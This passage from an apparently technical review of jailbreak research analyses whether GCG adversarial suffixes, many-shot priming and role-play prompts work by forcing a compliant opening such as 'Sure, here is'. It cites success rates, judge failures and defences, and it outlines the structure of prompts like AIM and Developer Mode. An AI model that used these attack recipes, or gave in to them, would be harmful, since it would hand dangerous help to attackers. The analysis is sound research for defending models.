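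Zou and colleagues considered aiming at a complete harmful answer instead. But the suffix would then have to produce one exact text when many others would do, and the attacker would need a new text for every request. "Sure" alone wouldn't tie the model to the topic, so the target also restates the request.

Researchers call an easily measured stand-in of this kind a surrogate objective. GCG raises the decomposition's opening factor, P(o | x, a), for one particular opening and ignores the continuation factor. It relies on a harmful answer usually following that opening.

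### The results from 2023

Aiming at "Sure, here is" seemed to work at first. Zou and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests and got Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chatbot, to attempt 99 of them and Llama-2-7B-Chat to attempt 56. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests at once did better on Llama-2, and worked on 84 of 100 new requests.

Suffixes optimised on small open-weight models also worked on commercial ones. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude, but the two GPT models differed widely. The detailed results, over 388 requests, are 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4, 66.0% for Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% for Claude 1 and 2.1% for Claude 2. These figures count a request as answered if any of several suffixes worked. The best single short suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. All of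 these models are 2023 versions, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

Simply asking for the opening was much less effective. When Zou and colleagues added an instruction to start with "Sure, here's", success rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4, and stayed at zero on PaLM-2 and both Claude models. We can't tell from these results whether the models ignored the instruction or followed it and then declined, so the results are weak evidence about the continuation factor.

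Some early results already fitted the surrogate badly. During one long search, success on the commercial models rose while the loss was falling quickly, then declined as the loss kept falling. That may only be overfitting, since the software measured the loss on the small source models and not on the ones under attack. A shared suffix also beat tailored ones on Llama-2, which is a little strange if what matters is how well a suffix forces the exact target for a given request. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* similarly reports that the best of 50 suffixes found on Llama-2, each optimised for one request, worked on 92% of all the harmful requests. The paper takes this as a sign that some suffixes switch off a safety feature inside the model instead of forcing a particular string. But a suffix that makes an affirmative opening likely for one request could easily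 do the same for others, so it may still work by producing that opening.

### Answers that begin well and then fail

Zhu and colleagues tested the surrogate more directly. They ran GCG with the standard target on 50 highly harmful requests against Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, and labelled 800 answers by hand. An answer counted as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. Roughly 90% of the attempts failed on each model.

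This standard is stricter than the "reasonable attempt" that Zou and colleagues asked for, which must explain part of the contrast with 99 out of 100. Vicuna was also easy to attack. When the attacks failed, Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 hardly ever did and tended to start with the target phrase and then give an answer that was no use to the attacker. Some of these answers restated the request, then added a disclaimer that the model could not provide what it had just announced. Another treated the request as a question about a computer game.

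Zhu and colleagues found that attempts with a lower loss produced fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers. The failure rate therefore stayed above 80% however low the loss went, when it should have fallen with the loss if the surrogate were sound. Longer suffixes give the search more room to lower the loss, but going from 20 to 40 tokens only raised success on Llama-3 from 12.8% to 16.4%, made no difference on Llama-3.1, and slightly reduced success on Gemma-2. On Llama-2, success doubled from 13.0% to 26.1%. Most of Llama-2's failures were refusals, which a lower loss does reduce. This probably explains why the surrogate looked better in 2023 than it does on later models.

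When Zhu and colleagues prefilled the exact target, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, the attack did not succeed significantly more often than GCG, so a weak search can't explain GCG's failures.

That last result is odd if suffixes act only through the opening. With 20-token suffixes, Llama-2 avoided a direct refusal in 27.7% of cases, and 47% of those answers were harmful. Forcing the opening every time should then have raised the success rate towards 47%. If it stayed near 13% on Llama-2, the suffix may also have made the continuation more harmful, like Attack B in the earlier example. Alternatively, the requests on which the suffix got past a refusal may have been those the model was least reluctant to answer, in which case the 47% would not apply to the other requests. Comparing the two conditions request by request would help to distinguish these explanations.

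Zhu and colleagues suggest that the newer models had undergone deeper safety training. Developers may have trained them specifically to avoid writing "Sure, here is" or to recover after writing it, but Zhu and colleagues have no direct evidence of what the developers did. Whatever the cause, a model that starts to comply and then backs out must have some protection beyond its first few tokens, at least after this opening. This limits how far the shallow account from the previous section applies.

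### How judges concealed the problem

These failures led common judges to badly overstate success on Gemma-2. Zhu and colleagues think the judges' developers worked mainly with older models, whose answers were usually either plain refusals or plainly harmful. The judge model from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, agreed with the human labels on 93.5% of Llama-2's answers but only 76.0% of Gemma-2's. StrongREJECT's agreement fell from 94.5% to 82.5%. Even for the judge that Zhu and colleagues designed to catch incomplete and unfaithful answers, agreement fell from 94.0% to 86.0%.

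Lenient judges also make differences between targets harder to see. In one experiment on Llama-3, the JailbreakBench judge gave the standard target a success rate of 38.0%, while a stricter judge gave it 14.1%. For a better-chosen target, the two judges nearly agreed, at 82.2% and 79.5%. The better target therefore raised the success rate more than fivefold under the stricter judge, but only about twofold under the JailbreakBench judge.

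The problem persists. In *ECHO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-3-12B often started to engage with a harmful request but gave no useful detail. The HarmBench judge tended to count these answers as successes, while StrongREJECT gave them low scores.

### Better-matched openings

Zhu and colleagues then kept GCG and changed only the target, using openings matched to each model and request. On Llama-3, the success rate rose from 12.8% to 54.6% with a 20-token suffix and from 16.4% to about 70% with a 40-token suffix. It rose from 14.1% to 79.5% when the search wrote the whole prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request. The paper's headline claim of 14% to 80% comes from this last version, which is the least restricted.

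The published breakdown of failures lets us estimate how much of the gain came from each factor. The next table does this for the 20-token results with a single target opening. As an approximation, we count every answer that was not a direct refusal as having got past the opening.

| Model | Not refused, standard target | Harmful among those | Not refused, matched opening | Harmful among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
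| Llama-2 | 27.7% | 47% | 30.0% | 80% |
| Llama-3 | 54.4% | 24% | 76.3% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1 | 51.7% | 32% | 82.0% | 55% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.0% | 12% | 83.0% | 51% |

On every model, the share of non-refused answers that were harmful rose by a larger factor than the share of answers that avoided refusal. This was clearest on Gemma-2, which refused outright more often with the matched openings. Overall success still rose from 11.2% to 42.0%, because far more of the answers it did give were harmful. So two openings that both announce compliance can lead to very different answers depending on their wording.

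A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Llama-3 seldom starts an answer with "Sure", so Zhu and colleagues tried "Here is" in place of "Sure, here is". GCG reached a lower loss with this easier target, but its success rate stayed the same or improved only slightly.

Across the four models and 50 requests, openings that led to harm more often when prefilled also led to harm more often when GCG aimed at them. We would expect this if the suffixes work by eliciting the opening. Matched openings also helped AutoDAN, a search method that writes its prompts in more natural language, raising its success on Llama-3 from 5.2% to 77.9%.

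The same judge helped to choose the openings and scored the results, which could have favoured the new method. This is not a serious worry, because three other judges found similar improvements in the whole-prompt experiment. However, Zhu and colleagues note that longer openings tended to lead to harm more often when prefilled. An opening that is long or specific enough may already contain some of the answer, in which case its success would be weaker evidence for the effect of a compliant start.

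### Scoring the whole answer

If the trouble is that GCG pays no attention to what follows the opening, a natural remedy is to score what follows. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced the fixed target with the expected harmfulness of the model's answer:

maximise over s: E[ harm(y) ], with y drawn from p(· | x, s)

Here y is an answer and harm(y) is a judge model's score between 0 and 1. Each round, the software generates a few answers, has the judge score them, and favours changes to the suffix that make the more harmful answers more likely. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this objective equals P(harm | x, a), the left side of the decomposition. Ordinary GCG is a special case in which the only answer considered is the target opening, which automatically scores 1.

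An example from Geisler and colleagues shows why this might help. Ordinary GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60% on one version of Gemma, which was close to ideal as measured by the loss. The model then completed the answer harmlessly, with text that read almost like mockery of the request.

They tested both objectives with the same search settings on 200 requests from HarmBench.

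| Model | Target opening | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

Success roughly doubled on the two Llama models. It had less room to rise on Vicuna, where the simple target already worked well. With a separate suffix for each request, ordinary GCG succeeded against Llama 2 on 56% of requests for Zou and colleagues, 32% for Geisler and colleagues and 13% for Zhu and colleagues (with 20-token suffixes). They used different requests and different standards of success, so these percentages mean little out of context.

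Some of the gain may come from the choice of judge. Geisler and colleagues used the same HarmBench judge to guide the search and to score the results, so the search could have exploited the judge's mistakes, and we have seen that this judge accepts many incomplete and unfaithful answers. They looked at random examples and saw no systematic problem. They also tried whole-answer scoring with a second search method, projected gradient descent, guided by a different judge. Success rose from 57% to 69% on Llama 3, from 17% to 22% on Llama 2, and by at least 26 points on both Gemma models. Whole-answer scoring therefore still helps when a different judge guides the search, but the gain on the Llama models is much smaller than with the first method. Because the search method changed too, we can't tell how much of that difference is due to the judge.

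Whole-answer scoring is also slower than ordinary GCG, with each round taking about nine times as long in one comparison. When both methods had the same running time on Llama 3, whole-answer scoring still did better for most running times, so extra computation doesn't explain the result.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison in October 2026, with a search that rewords the request instead of adding a suffix. They tried 100 requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and changed only the score that guided the search. The success rate was 1% with random scores, 8% when the score was the probability of "Sure, here is", and 59% when a model rated the harmfulness of the whole answer.

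The second score differs from GCG's objective, although Wu and colleagues describe it as exactly the same. It targets only "Sure, here is" and omits the restated request, which Zou and colleagues had added for good reason. Wu and colleagues also conclude that this score produced affirmative openings but failed to steer the rest of the answer. The comparison reports only final success, so it is equally possible that rewording the request seldom got Llama-2 to write the opening. The 59% is easier to trust because people checked the automatic judge on answers from two models attacked with the same method. Two people who could not see the automatic scores labelled 200 of these answers and judged 70.5% and 72.5% of them harmful, compared with 71.0% for the HarmBench judge.

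### A poor target, or only a stand-in?

These results may mean that the opening does decide the outcome and "Sure, here is" is a bad choice, or that the opening was only ever a rough stand-in for the whole answer and attacks improve once they stop relying on it. Geisler and colleagues tried both remedies on Llama 3, separately and together.

| | Standard opening | Better-matched opening |
|---|---|---|
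| Ordinary GCG objective | 35% | 70% |
| Whole-answer scoring | 73% | 81% |

A better opening alone worked almost as well as scoring the whole answer. The three-point gap is about six requests out of 200, too few to be meaningful. This favours the first reading, at least for Llama 3, because changing the opening should not have doubled success if the opening were a poor guide to the rest of the answer.

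Adding whole-answer scoring to the better opening gained another 11 points. The gain was much larger on a version of Llama 3 with extra training against such attacks, from 14% to 48%. The second reading may therefore matter more as models get better at recovering from compliant openings.

However, the whole-answer scoring that Geisler and colleagues tested still aims partly at the opening. A target opening remains among the answers that guide the search. They also gave the first token of an answer five times the weight of the 128th because they considered early tokens especially important, though they say this weighting wasn't pivotal to the results.

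Their examples do show that the standard phrase is unnecessary. In one run on Llama 3, the model's most likely answer became harmful by the seventeenth step, although the target opening had not become very likely. The probability of the target then fell. The model may have used some other affirmative opening, so this counts only against the importance of one phrase. Geisler and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes refused in their first sentences and then provided the harmful content anyway, which is harder to reconcile with the first reading. They don't report how often this happened, but a compliant opening can't have caused the harmful content in these cases.

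Neither reading settles the exclusivity claim, which allows some openings to be far more dangerous than others as long as the attack has no effect beyond producing the opening. The failure of "Sure, here is" therefore counts against the claim that this phrase is sufficient, but not against exclusivity. The success of whole-answer scoring is also compatible with exclusivity, since the search might work by finding suffixes that produce better openings, including ones nobody had thought to aim for.

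Only the fixed-opening comparison could settle this, and none of these studies reports it. The closest evidence is the correlation that Zhu and colleagues found between prefilled openings and GCG's results, but it would appear even if every suffix also made the rest of the answer somewhat more harmful. I think the choice of opening explains most of the improvement on ordinary Llama 3, though the suffix may well have a further effect.

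## Does many-shot priming work by setting the first words?

GCG targets a chosen opening, so it was likely to work partly through that opening. Many-shot priming supplies only examples of compliance, with no target opening, and relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that performance on ordinary tasks improved significantly when prompts contained hundreds or thousands of examples rather than a few.

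### The original study

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) wrote their demonstrations with a model that follows instructions but was not trained to refuse. They shuffled hundreds of question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a dialogue, added the target question and sent everything as a single message. They attacked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, though most experiments used only Claude 2.0.

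On harmful requests, five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently, and success was still rising when the prompts reached about 70,000 tokens. On yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models give the bad answers. When the questions were harmless and the demonstrations showed the assistant insulting the user, eight demonstrations produced insults about half the time, and 256 did so more than 90% of the time.

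For the harmful requests, a classifier separated refusals from potentially harmful answers. It was right on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled examples, but its results are better evidence about the opening factor than about the quality of what follows. Some of the researchers also ran the attack on 200 HarmBench requests and had GPT-4 check whether each answer showed the harmful behaviour or clearly attempted it. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests, compared with 2% for the best method HarmBench had previously reported against Claude 2.0.

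### The power law

Success rates reveal little while an attack almost always fails. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how probable the model considered a particular harmful answer, and found that

−E[ log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations) ] = C n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-likelihood, which falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. C sets the height of the curve, the exponent α sets how quickly it falls, and K is the level it approaches as the attacker adds demonstrations. If K is zero, the law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with slope −α and an intercept set by C. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, meaning they learned faster from the demonstrations.

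Anil and colleagues plot their fits as curves but don't list the numbers, so the exponents for a worked example have to come from a simplified model in their appendix. In that model, one component averages what it picks up from each demonstration. If every demonstration contributes the same thing, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so α is 1. If the demonstrations share a task but differ in content, the differences average out more slowly, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and α is 1/2.

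Suppose that C is 5, K is 0 and the harmful answer is a single word. Its typical probability is then as follows.

| Demonstrations | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 29% | 73% |
| 64 | 54% | 92% |
| 256 | 73% | 98% |

Now suppose that safety training doubles C to 10. This makes the harmful answer about 150 times less likely after one demonstration. But the number of demonstrations needed to make that answer 50% likely rises only from 52 to 208 if α is 1/2, and from about 7 to 14 if α is 1.

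Ordinary safety training, whether by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, raised the intercept and left the slope about the same. Anil and colleagues then trained models to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts with up to ten demonstrations, and again only the intercept changed. They tested the supervised version of this training with at most 30 demonstrations, so the conclusion that it would fail against hundreds is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

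Anil and colleagues add up the negative log-probability of every token in the answer, so the intercept doesn't measure the opening alone. For the harmful requests, the totals they plot lie roughly between 400 and 560. Raising an opening from a one-in-a-million chance to near certainty would take only about 14 off such a total, so any larger fall has to come partly from later tokens. A larger fall doesn't prove that the demonstrations weaken safety throughout the answer. The demonstrations and the target answers were written by the same model, so the model under attack could also have been learning their shared style and formatting.

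### Copying an opening or inferring an assistant

There are two natural explanations of why the demonstrations work, and they lead to different predictions. On the copying account, the model repeats the compliant opening found in every demonstrated answer, and the rest of its answer follows as it would after prefilling. On the inference account, the model infers from the examples what kind of assistant it is supposed to be, and this affects every token it writes.

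| Change to the attack | Copying account | Inference account |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless demonstrations | Still work, since harmless answers also start by helping | Work poorly, since any normal assistant answers harmless questions |
| One harmful demonstration repeated | Works at least as well as a varied set | Works less well, since repetition adds little evidence |
| Harmful demonstrations on another topic | Work if their openings suit the new request | Work if they are varied enough to suggest general compliance |
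| Harmful demonstrations with varied openings | Work less well | Work about as well |
| Refusal opening forced after the demonstrations | Removes the effect | Leaves some extra tendency to return to harmful content |

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) gives the inference account a mathematical form, for models that accept images as well as text. It treats the model as choosing between a harmful and a benign mode of answering. In its simplest form, Bayes' rule gives

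log [ P(harmful mode | demonstrations) / P(benign mode | demonstrations) ] = b + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

where b is the log-odds before any demonstrations and eᵢ is the evidence from demonstration i, positive if it is harmful and negative if it is harmless. Similar demonstrations are partly redundant and add less than their simple sum, which is why a varied set should be more effective.

This has to be reconciled with the power law. If every demonstration added the same amount of evidence, the chance of the benign mode would eventually fall exponentially, much faster than a power law. A power law requires the log-odds against the benign mode to grow with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, so that going from 100 to 200 adds only as much evidence as going from one to two. Redundancy among the demonstrations might explain this slowdown, but only if it produces that logarithmic growth.

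### What the demonstrations contain

The insult test is the best evidence in Anil and colleagues' paper against simple copying. The three insulting answers they print begin with an apology, a question and a statement, so none has an affirmative opening. The questions Claude 2.0 was asked were harmless, so there was no refusal to overcome. With enough demonstrations, it nearly always produced insults. It must have learned something about the kind of answer expected, which shows that demonstrations can affect more than a fixed set of first words. They may still work differently on harmful requests, where training has made refusal openings so likely.

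None of the four printed answers to harmful requests opens with a phrase like "Sure, here is" either. Three start directly with a numbered list, and the fourth starts by agreeing with the premise of the question. A model could still copy the list opening, which might work just as well as a compliant start.

Changing the topic of the demonstrations gave a more ambiguous result. When the target requests were about deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture of every category except deception worked as well as demonstrations about deception. The inference account predicts this. However, the printed discrimination answer is an essay and the printed deception answer is a list, so the discrimination demonstrations may have taught the model an unsuitable opening. Most other categories showed a similar pattern, though the mixtures usually did somewhat worse than demonstrations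 on the target topic.

Anil and colleagues also combined many-shot priming with other attacks. In one combination, they added the same affirmative phrase to every demonstration and to the final request, which increased success at every prompt length they tried. This nearly tests the effect of more demonstrations with the opening held fixed, since the phrase stayed the same and success still depended on the number of demonstrations. However, the phrase was part of the prompt, so the model could still start its answer with a refusal.

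A GCG suffix greatly increased the probability of a harmful answer when there were no demonstrations, but had a much smaller effect in longer prompts. This would be expected if both attacks work by making a compliant opening likely, because the demonstrations would leave the suffix less to add. Anil and colleagues suspect instead that the suffix only works at a certain position in the prompt, and that adding demonstrations moves it.

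### Harmless, repeated and meaningless demonstrations

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, varied the content much more widely, in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 clearly harmful requests, with five random orderings of the examples. GPT-4o judged the answers using instructions that focused on whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so these results also mainly concern the opening factor.

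With harmful demonstrations and a neutral instruction at the top of the prompt, the attack succeeded often only after hundreds of demonstrations, and on some models it never did. Between 256 and 512 demonstrations, the success rate rose from 10% to 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 78% on Llama-3.1-70B. With 512, it reached 22% on Qwen2.5-14B and only 4% on Qwen2.5-72B, and it stayed at zero on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. This doesn't look like a gradual power law. But Kim and colleagues always used the most probable token, so a gradual change in probability could appear as a sudden jump once compliance became more probable than refusal.

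They tested the other kinds of content only with an instruction that tells the model to play an unrestricted role and start its answer with a particular phrase. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the model is told how to begin regardless of what the demonstrations contain. The table gives success rates with that instruction.

| Demonstrations | Qwen2.5-7B, 512 examples | Llama-3.1-70B, 512 examples | Llama-3.1-70B, 8 examples |
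|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 86.6% | 84.8% | 4.0% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 50.0% | 67.7% | 29.0% |
| Harmless | 70.8% | 33.1% | 89.5% |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 10.0% | 76.0% | 60.5% |
| One harmful example repeated | 4.4% | 79.1% | 18.8% |
| One harmless example repeated | 8.4% | 84.5% | 52.0% |

Without demonstrations, the same instruction succeeded about 10% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 3% on Llama-3.1-70B.

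On Qwen2.5-7B, the repetition result is evidence against the copying account. Identical openings should be the easiest to copy, yet 512 repetitions of one harmful example did not help the attack, while 512 different harmful examples succeeded on most requests. The inference account predicts this difference, but the harmless examples, which also worked well, are harder for it to explain.

With eight examples, Llama-3.1-70B was far more vulnerable after harmless demonstrations than after harmful ones. The copying account can explain why harmless demonstrations worked, but neither account explains why harmful ones were so much less effective. Safety training may have taught the model to treat a series of harmful exchanges as a warning sign. Kim and colleagues note that Meta reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, and they found that the base version of the 8B model was instead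 more vulnerable after harmful demonstrations. The role instruction also mattered greatly in short prompts. With two harmful demonstrations, Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers about half the time under that instruction and never under the neutral one.

Some results fit neither account. Continuous placeholder text contains no questions or answers, so it has no opening to copy and no assistant to imitate, yet at full length it succeeded 95.3% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B. Kim and colleagues conclude that prompt length matters most and that long prompts weaken safety training in general. This is plausible for Llama-3.1-70B, though a full-length prompt of ordinary essays succeeded only 14.7% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, success at full length under the role instruction ranged from 4.4% to 95.6% depending on the content, so length can't be the whole explanation there.

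Kim and colleagues also changed the number of harmful demonstrations while keeping the total length at about 128,000 tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time with 128 long demonstrations and 64.0% with 2,048 short ones, so sixteen times as many compliant openings did not help. With only 128 of the short demonstrations, it succeeded 2.0% of the time. If the model simply copied the most common opening, the attack's success should have depended more on the number of examples than on their length.

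They found no consistent advantage for mixed topics, unlike Anil and colleagues, but success rates did differ between single topics. On Llama-3.1-70B, full-length prompts about criminal activity succeeded every time, while those about discrimination succeeded 42.8% of the time. Discrimination was also the single topic that failed in Anil and colleagues' main example, so the topic may have contributed to that failure along with the lack of variety.

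### Evidence from probabilities and activations

Results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the opening still matters a good deal. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on this model, so demonstrations make harmful answers more probable. But Kim and colleagues found that the attack's success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range of demonstration counts, even as the negative log-likelihood fell steadily. In *Blink of an eye* (2025), prefilling a few tokens of a compliant phrase sharply increased the same model's harmful answers. The simplest reading is that the demonstrations made the later text more likely without getting the model past its refusal opening. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used different requests and judges.

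Two studies measured how the model's internal activations change as the number of demonstrations grows. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. For the same harmful request, these activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones as demonstrations were added. The paper compares this to a small amount of fine-tuning. This shift seems to favour the inference account, but the model uses the activations at that position to choose its first word, so a change there could affect the opening and little else.

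Anil and colleagues report the other result in the conference version of their paper. They replaced the usual speaker labels with different ones, and as the number of demonstrations grew, the model's representations of the new labels became more like those of the real user and assistant labels. The model was therefore learning the structure of the conversation as well as how answers begin. Neither study reports how the probabilities of the first few answer tokens change alongside these activations.

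### Defences within the prompt

Anil and colleagues reduced the success rate of an attack with 205 demonstrations from 61% to 2% only by adding a warning before the demonstrations and another after the final question. Putting 20 examples of refusal before the attack reduced it only to 54%. This is close to the roughly 56% expected if the model copied openings in proportion to their frequency, but the inference account also predicts a small effect when harmful examples outnumber refusals ten to one.

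The 2026 paper on activations proposes a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one fixed safety demonstration without further training. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), which announced the original study, reported that the company had already introduced mitigations on its own systems. A defence that restores the refusal opening could stop the attack under either account, so the success of these defences is weak evidence about the mechanism.

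### The missing experiment

None of these studies separates the effect of demonstrations on the opening from their effect on the rest of the answer. Researchers could separate the two with the fixed-opening comparison, by prefilling the same compliant words after no demonstrations, after harmful ones, and after harmless ones of the same total length. If harmful demonstrations work only through the opening, the three conditions should produce equally harmful answers.

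Starting the model's answers to the same prompts with a refusal would test whether demonstrations help it return to harmful content. A few words of refusal make even base models much safer, so the useful comparison is between refusal openings with and without demonstrations. It would also help to edit the demonstrations so that the same harmful answers have varied openings in one condition and identical openings in another.

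Harmful demonstrations may also teach a model to write longer or better organised answers, which a judge could score as more harmful. Repeating the experiment on a model with no refusal training would show how much of any increase in score came from this change in writing.

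## Does role-play work by setting the first words?

A role-play jailbreak relies on instructions rather than the examples used in many-shot priming. A typical role-play prompt gives the model a character to play or a story to write, forbids it to refuse, and tells it which words to start its answer with. The last of these instructions directly tries to set the first tokens. The ban on refusing rules out some openings but doesn't specify one. The character or story doesn't specify an opening either, so it fits the shared mechanism only if it works entirely by changing how the answer starts.

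### What the early role-play prompts contained

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests. Half the requests came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and half were adapted from Anthropic's tests. The researchers labelled each answer by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the right topic, or unclear. They did not grade the answers' quality.

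Four of the methods were role-play prompts from a website that collected popular jailbreaks. The table shows how often each drew a harmful answer.

| Role-play prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Developer Mode | 53% | 0% | 78% |
| Developer Mode with a rant | 50% | 9% | 97% |
| Evil Confidant | 0% | 0% | 66% |

All four prompts give the model a character to play, tell it to be immoral or ignore content policy, and supply a label or phrase to write before the harmful part. We therefore can't tell from the rates what effect the character had on its own.

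Evil Confidant never worked on GPT-4 as a user's message, but the same instructions succeeded on 53% of requests as a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The required label was the same in both cases, so requiring a label is not enough to make the jailbreak work.

The Developer Mode prompt with a rant instructs the model to complain about the request first and then write a sentence that rejects the rules. It worked about as well on GPT-4 as the version without the rant. If GPT-4 followed these instructions, its answers began with a complaint and turned compliant later. In that case, a compliant phrase may have mattered, but it would have come after the first five to twenty tokens.

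Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, although their results show three successes for the rant version. They suggest that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also failed to answer a harmless question about unicorns under the AIM and Evil Confidant role-play prompts, so it was probably reacting to the role-play itself as well as to the request.

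### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues explain these attacks by what they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. (They give a separate explanation, safety training that fails to generalise, for attacks that use unfamiliar inputs.)

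They propose that a dictated opening works in two steps. First, the model writes the requested words, because asking for them is harmless in itself and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions. Second, a refusal is unlikely to follow those words, so the model goes on to answer. This second step is also what makes prefilling work. A ban on refusal phrases works in two steps as well. The model avoids the words that start a typical refusal and begins some other answer, then tends to continue it.

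They tested both ideas with controls. In one, they instructed the model to start with "Hello!" instead of a compliant opening. In the other, they reversed the ban's rules to encourage the model to apologise and add disclaimers.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Dictated compliant opening | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Dictated "Hello!" | 6% | 0% | 3% |
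| Ban on refusal phrases | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Inverted ban | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The wording of the opening seems to matter, not just the instruction to start with a particular opening. But the difference on GPT-4 is only seven successes against two, out of 32 requests. The ban has a clearer effect, with eight successes compared with none for the inverted version and one without any attack.

The controls changed more than one thing at a time. Wei and colleagues dictated a compliant opening in the voice of a gleeful villain who no longer cares about the rules, so replacing it with "Hello!" removed the character as well as the promise to comply. A plain "Sure, here is" would have been a useful third condition. The ban covered the whole answer and prohibited disclaimers and negative remarks about the subject, so it could have worked partly by stopping the model from returning to refusal later,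 which would raise the continuation factor.

Claude's zero for the dictated opening is also hard to interpret. In an answer that Wei and colleagues print, Claude apologised immediately and never wrote the requested words, so we can't tell what it would have done after writing them. A request for an opening has to overcome refusal training before it can have any effect, whereas prefilling puts the words in the answer directly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) focused on this difference in position in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, studying compliant text placed at the beginning of the output itself.

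Dictated openings still work on some open-weight models newer than those from 2023. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested an attack of this kind in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. It succeeded on 98.0% of requests to Falcon-Mamba-7B and 47.5% of requests to RWKV-6, two models that process text without the attention mechanism used in transformers. The attacks they list don't include a neutral greeting for comparison, so these rates don't show how much the attack's success depends on the wording of the opening.

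All of this is evidence about dictated openings and bans. To find out what role-play itself does, an experiment has to leave them out.

### A character and a scenario on their own

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran such an experiment in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play prompts, which cast the model as a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a member of a team simulating an attack, or a historian of security breaches. They divided each prompt into three parts: a persona, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions that contained the task, the rules and a cue for the answer. They tried all eight combinations of these parts on 457 harmful requests with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

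The table gives averages over the three models, the four prompts and the two benchmarks that supplied the requests. We calculated the last column from the other two.

| Parts included | Harmful | Refused | Harmful among answers not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 13.9% | 78.0% | 63% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 66% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 54% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 75% |
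| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 66% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 85% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 86% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 84% |

A persona or a scenario alone made little difference. Together they raised the rate of harmful answers from 13.9% to 50.5%, though the prompts didn't forbid refusals or tell the model how to begin. Role-play can therefore work without setting the model's first words.

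Role-play may still work by changing the model's choice of opening. The persona and scenario cut refusals from 78.0% to 23.6%, but the harmful share of the answers that weren't refusals rose only from 63% to 66%. Attack A in the earlier example, which raises only the opening factor, produces the same pattern.

The closing instructions look more like Attack B. A scenario with closing instructions was refused as often as a scenario with a persona but produced harmful answers 65.8% of the time instead of 50.5%, so the refusal rate can't explain the 15-point gap. The gap also can't be credited to the answer cue alone, because the closing instructions included the task, and in at least some of the prompts the task asked for a step-by-step account. That would make an answer more useful to an attacker however it began.

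These inferences are approximate. Chowdhury and colleagues labelled whole answers, so one that began with a disclaimer and then gave harmful help counted as harmful, not refused. Different combinations may have got past refusal on different requests, which could hide a rise in the continuation factor. The experiment cut off answers from these models after 256 tokens, so an answer that spent most of that length setting a scene might not have reached the harmful part. Model judges assigned the labels, and people did not check a representative sample of them.

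### What a character does to the rest of the answer

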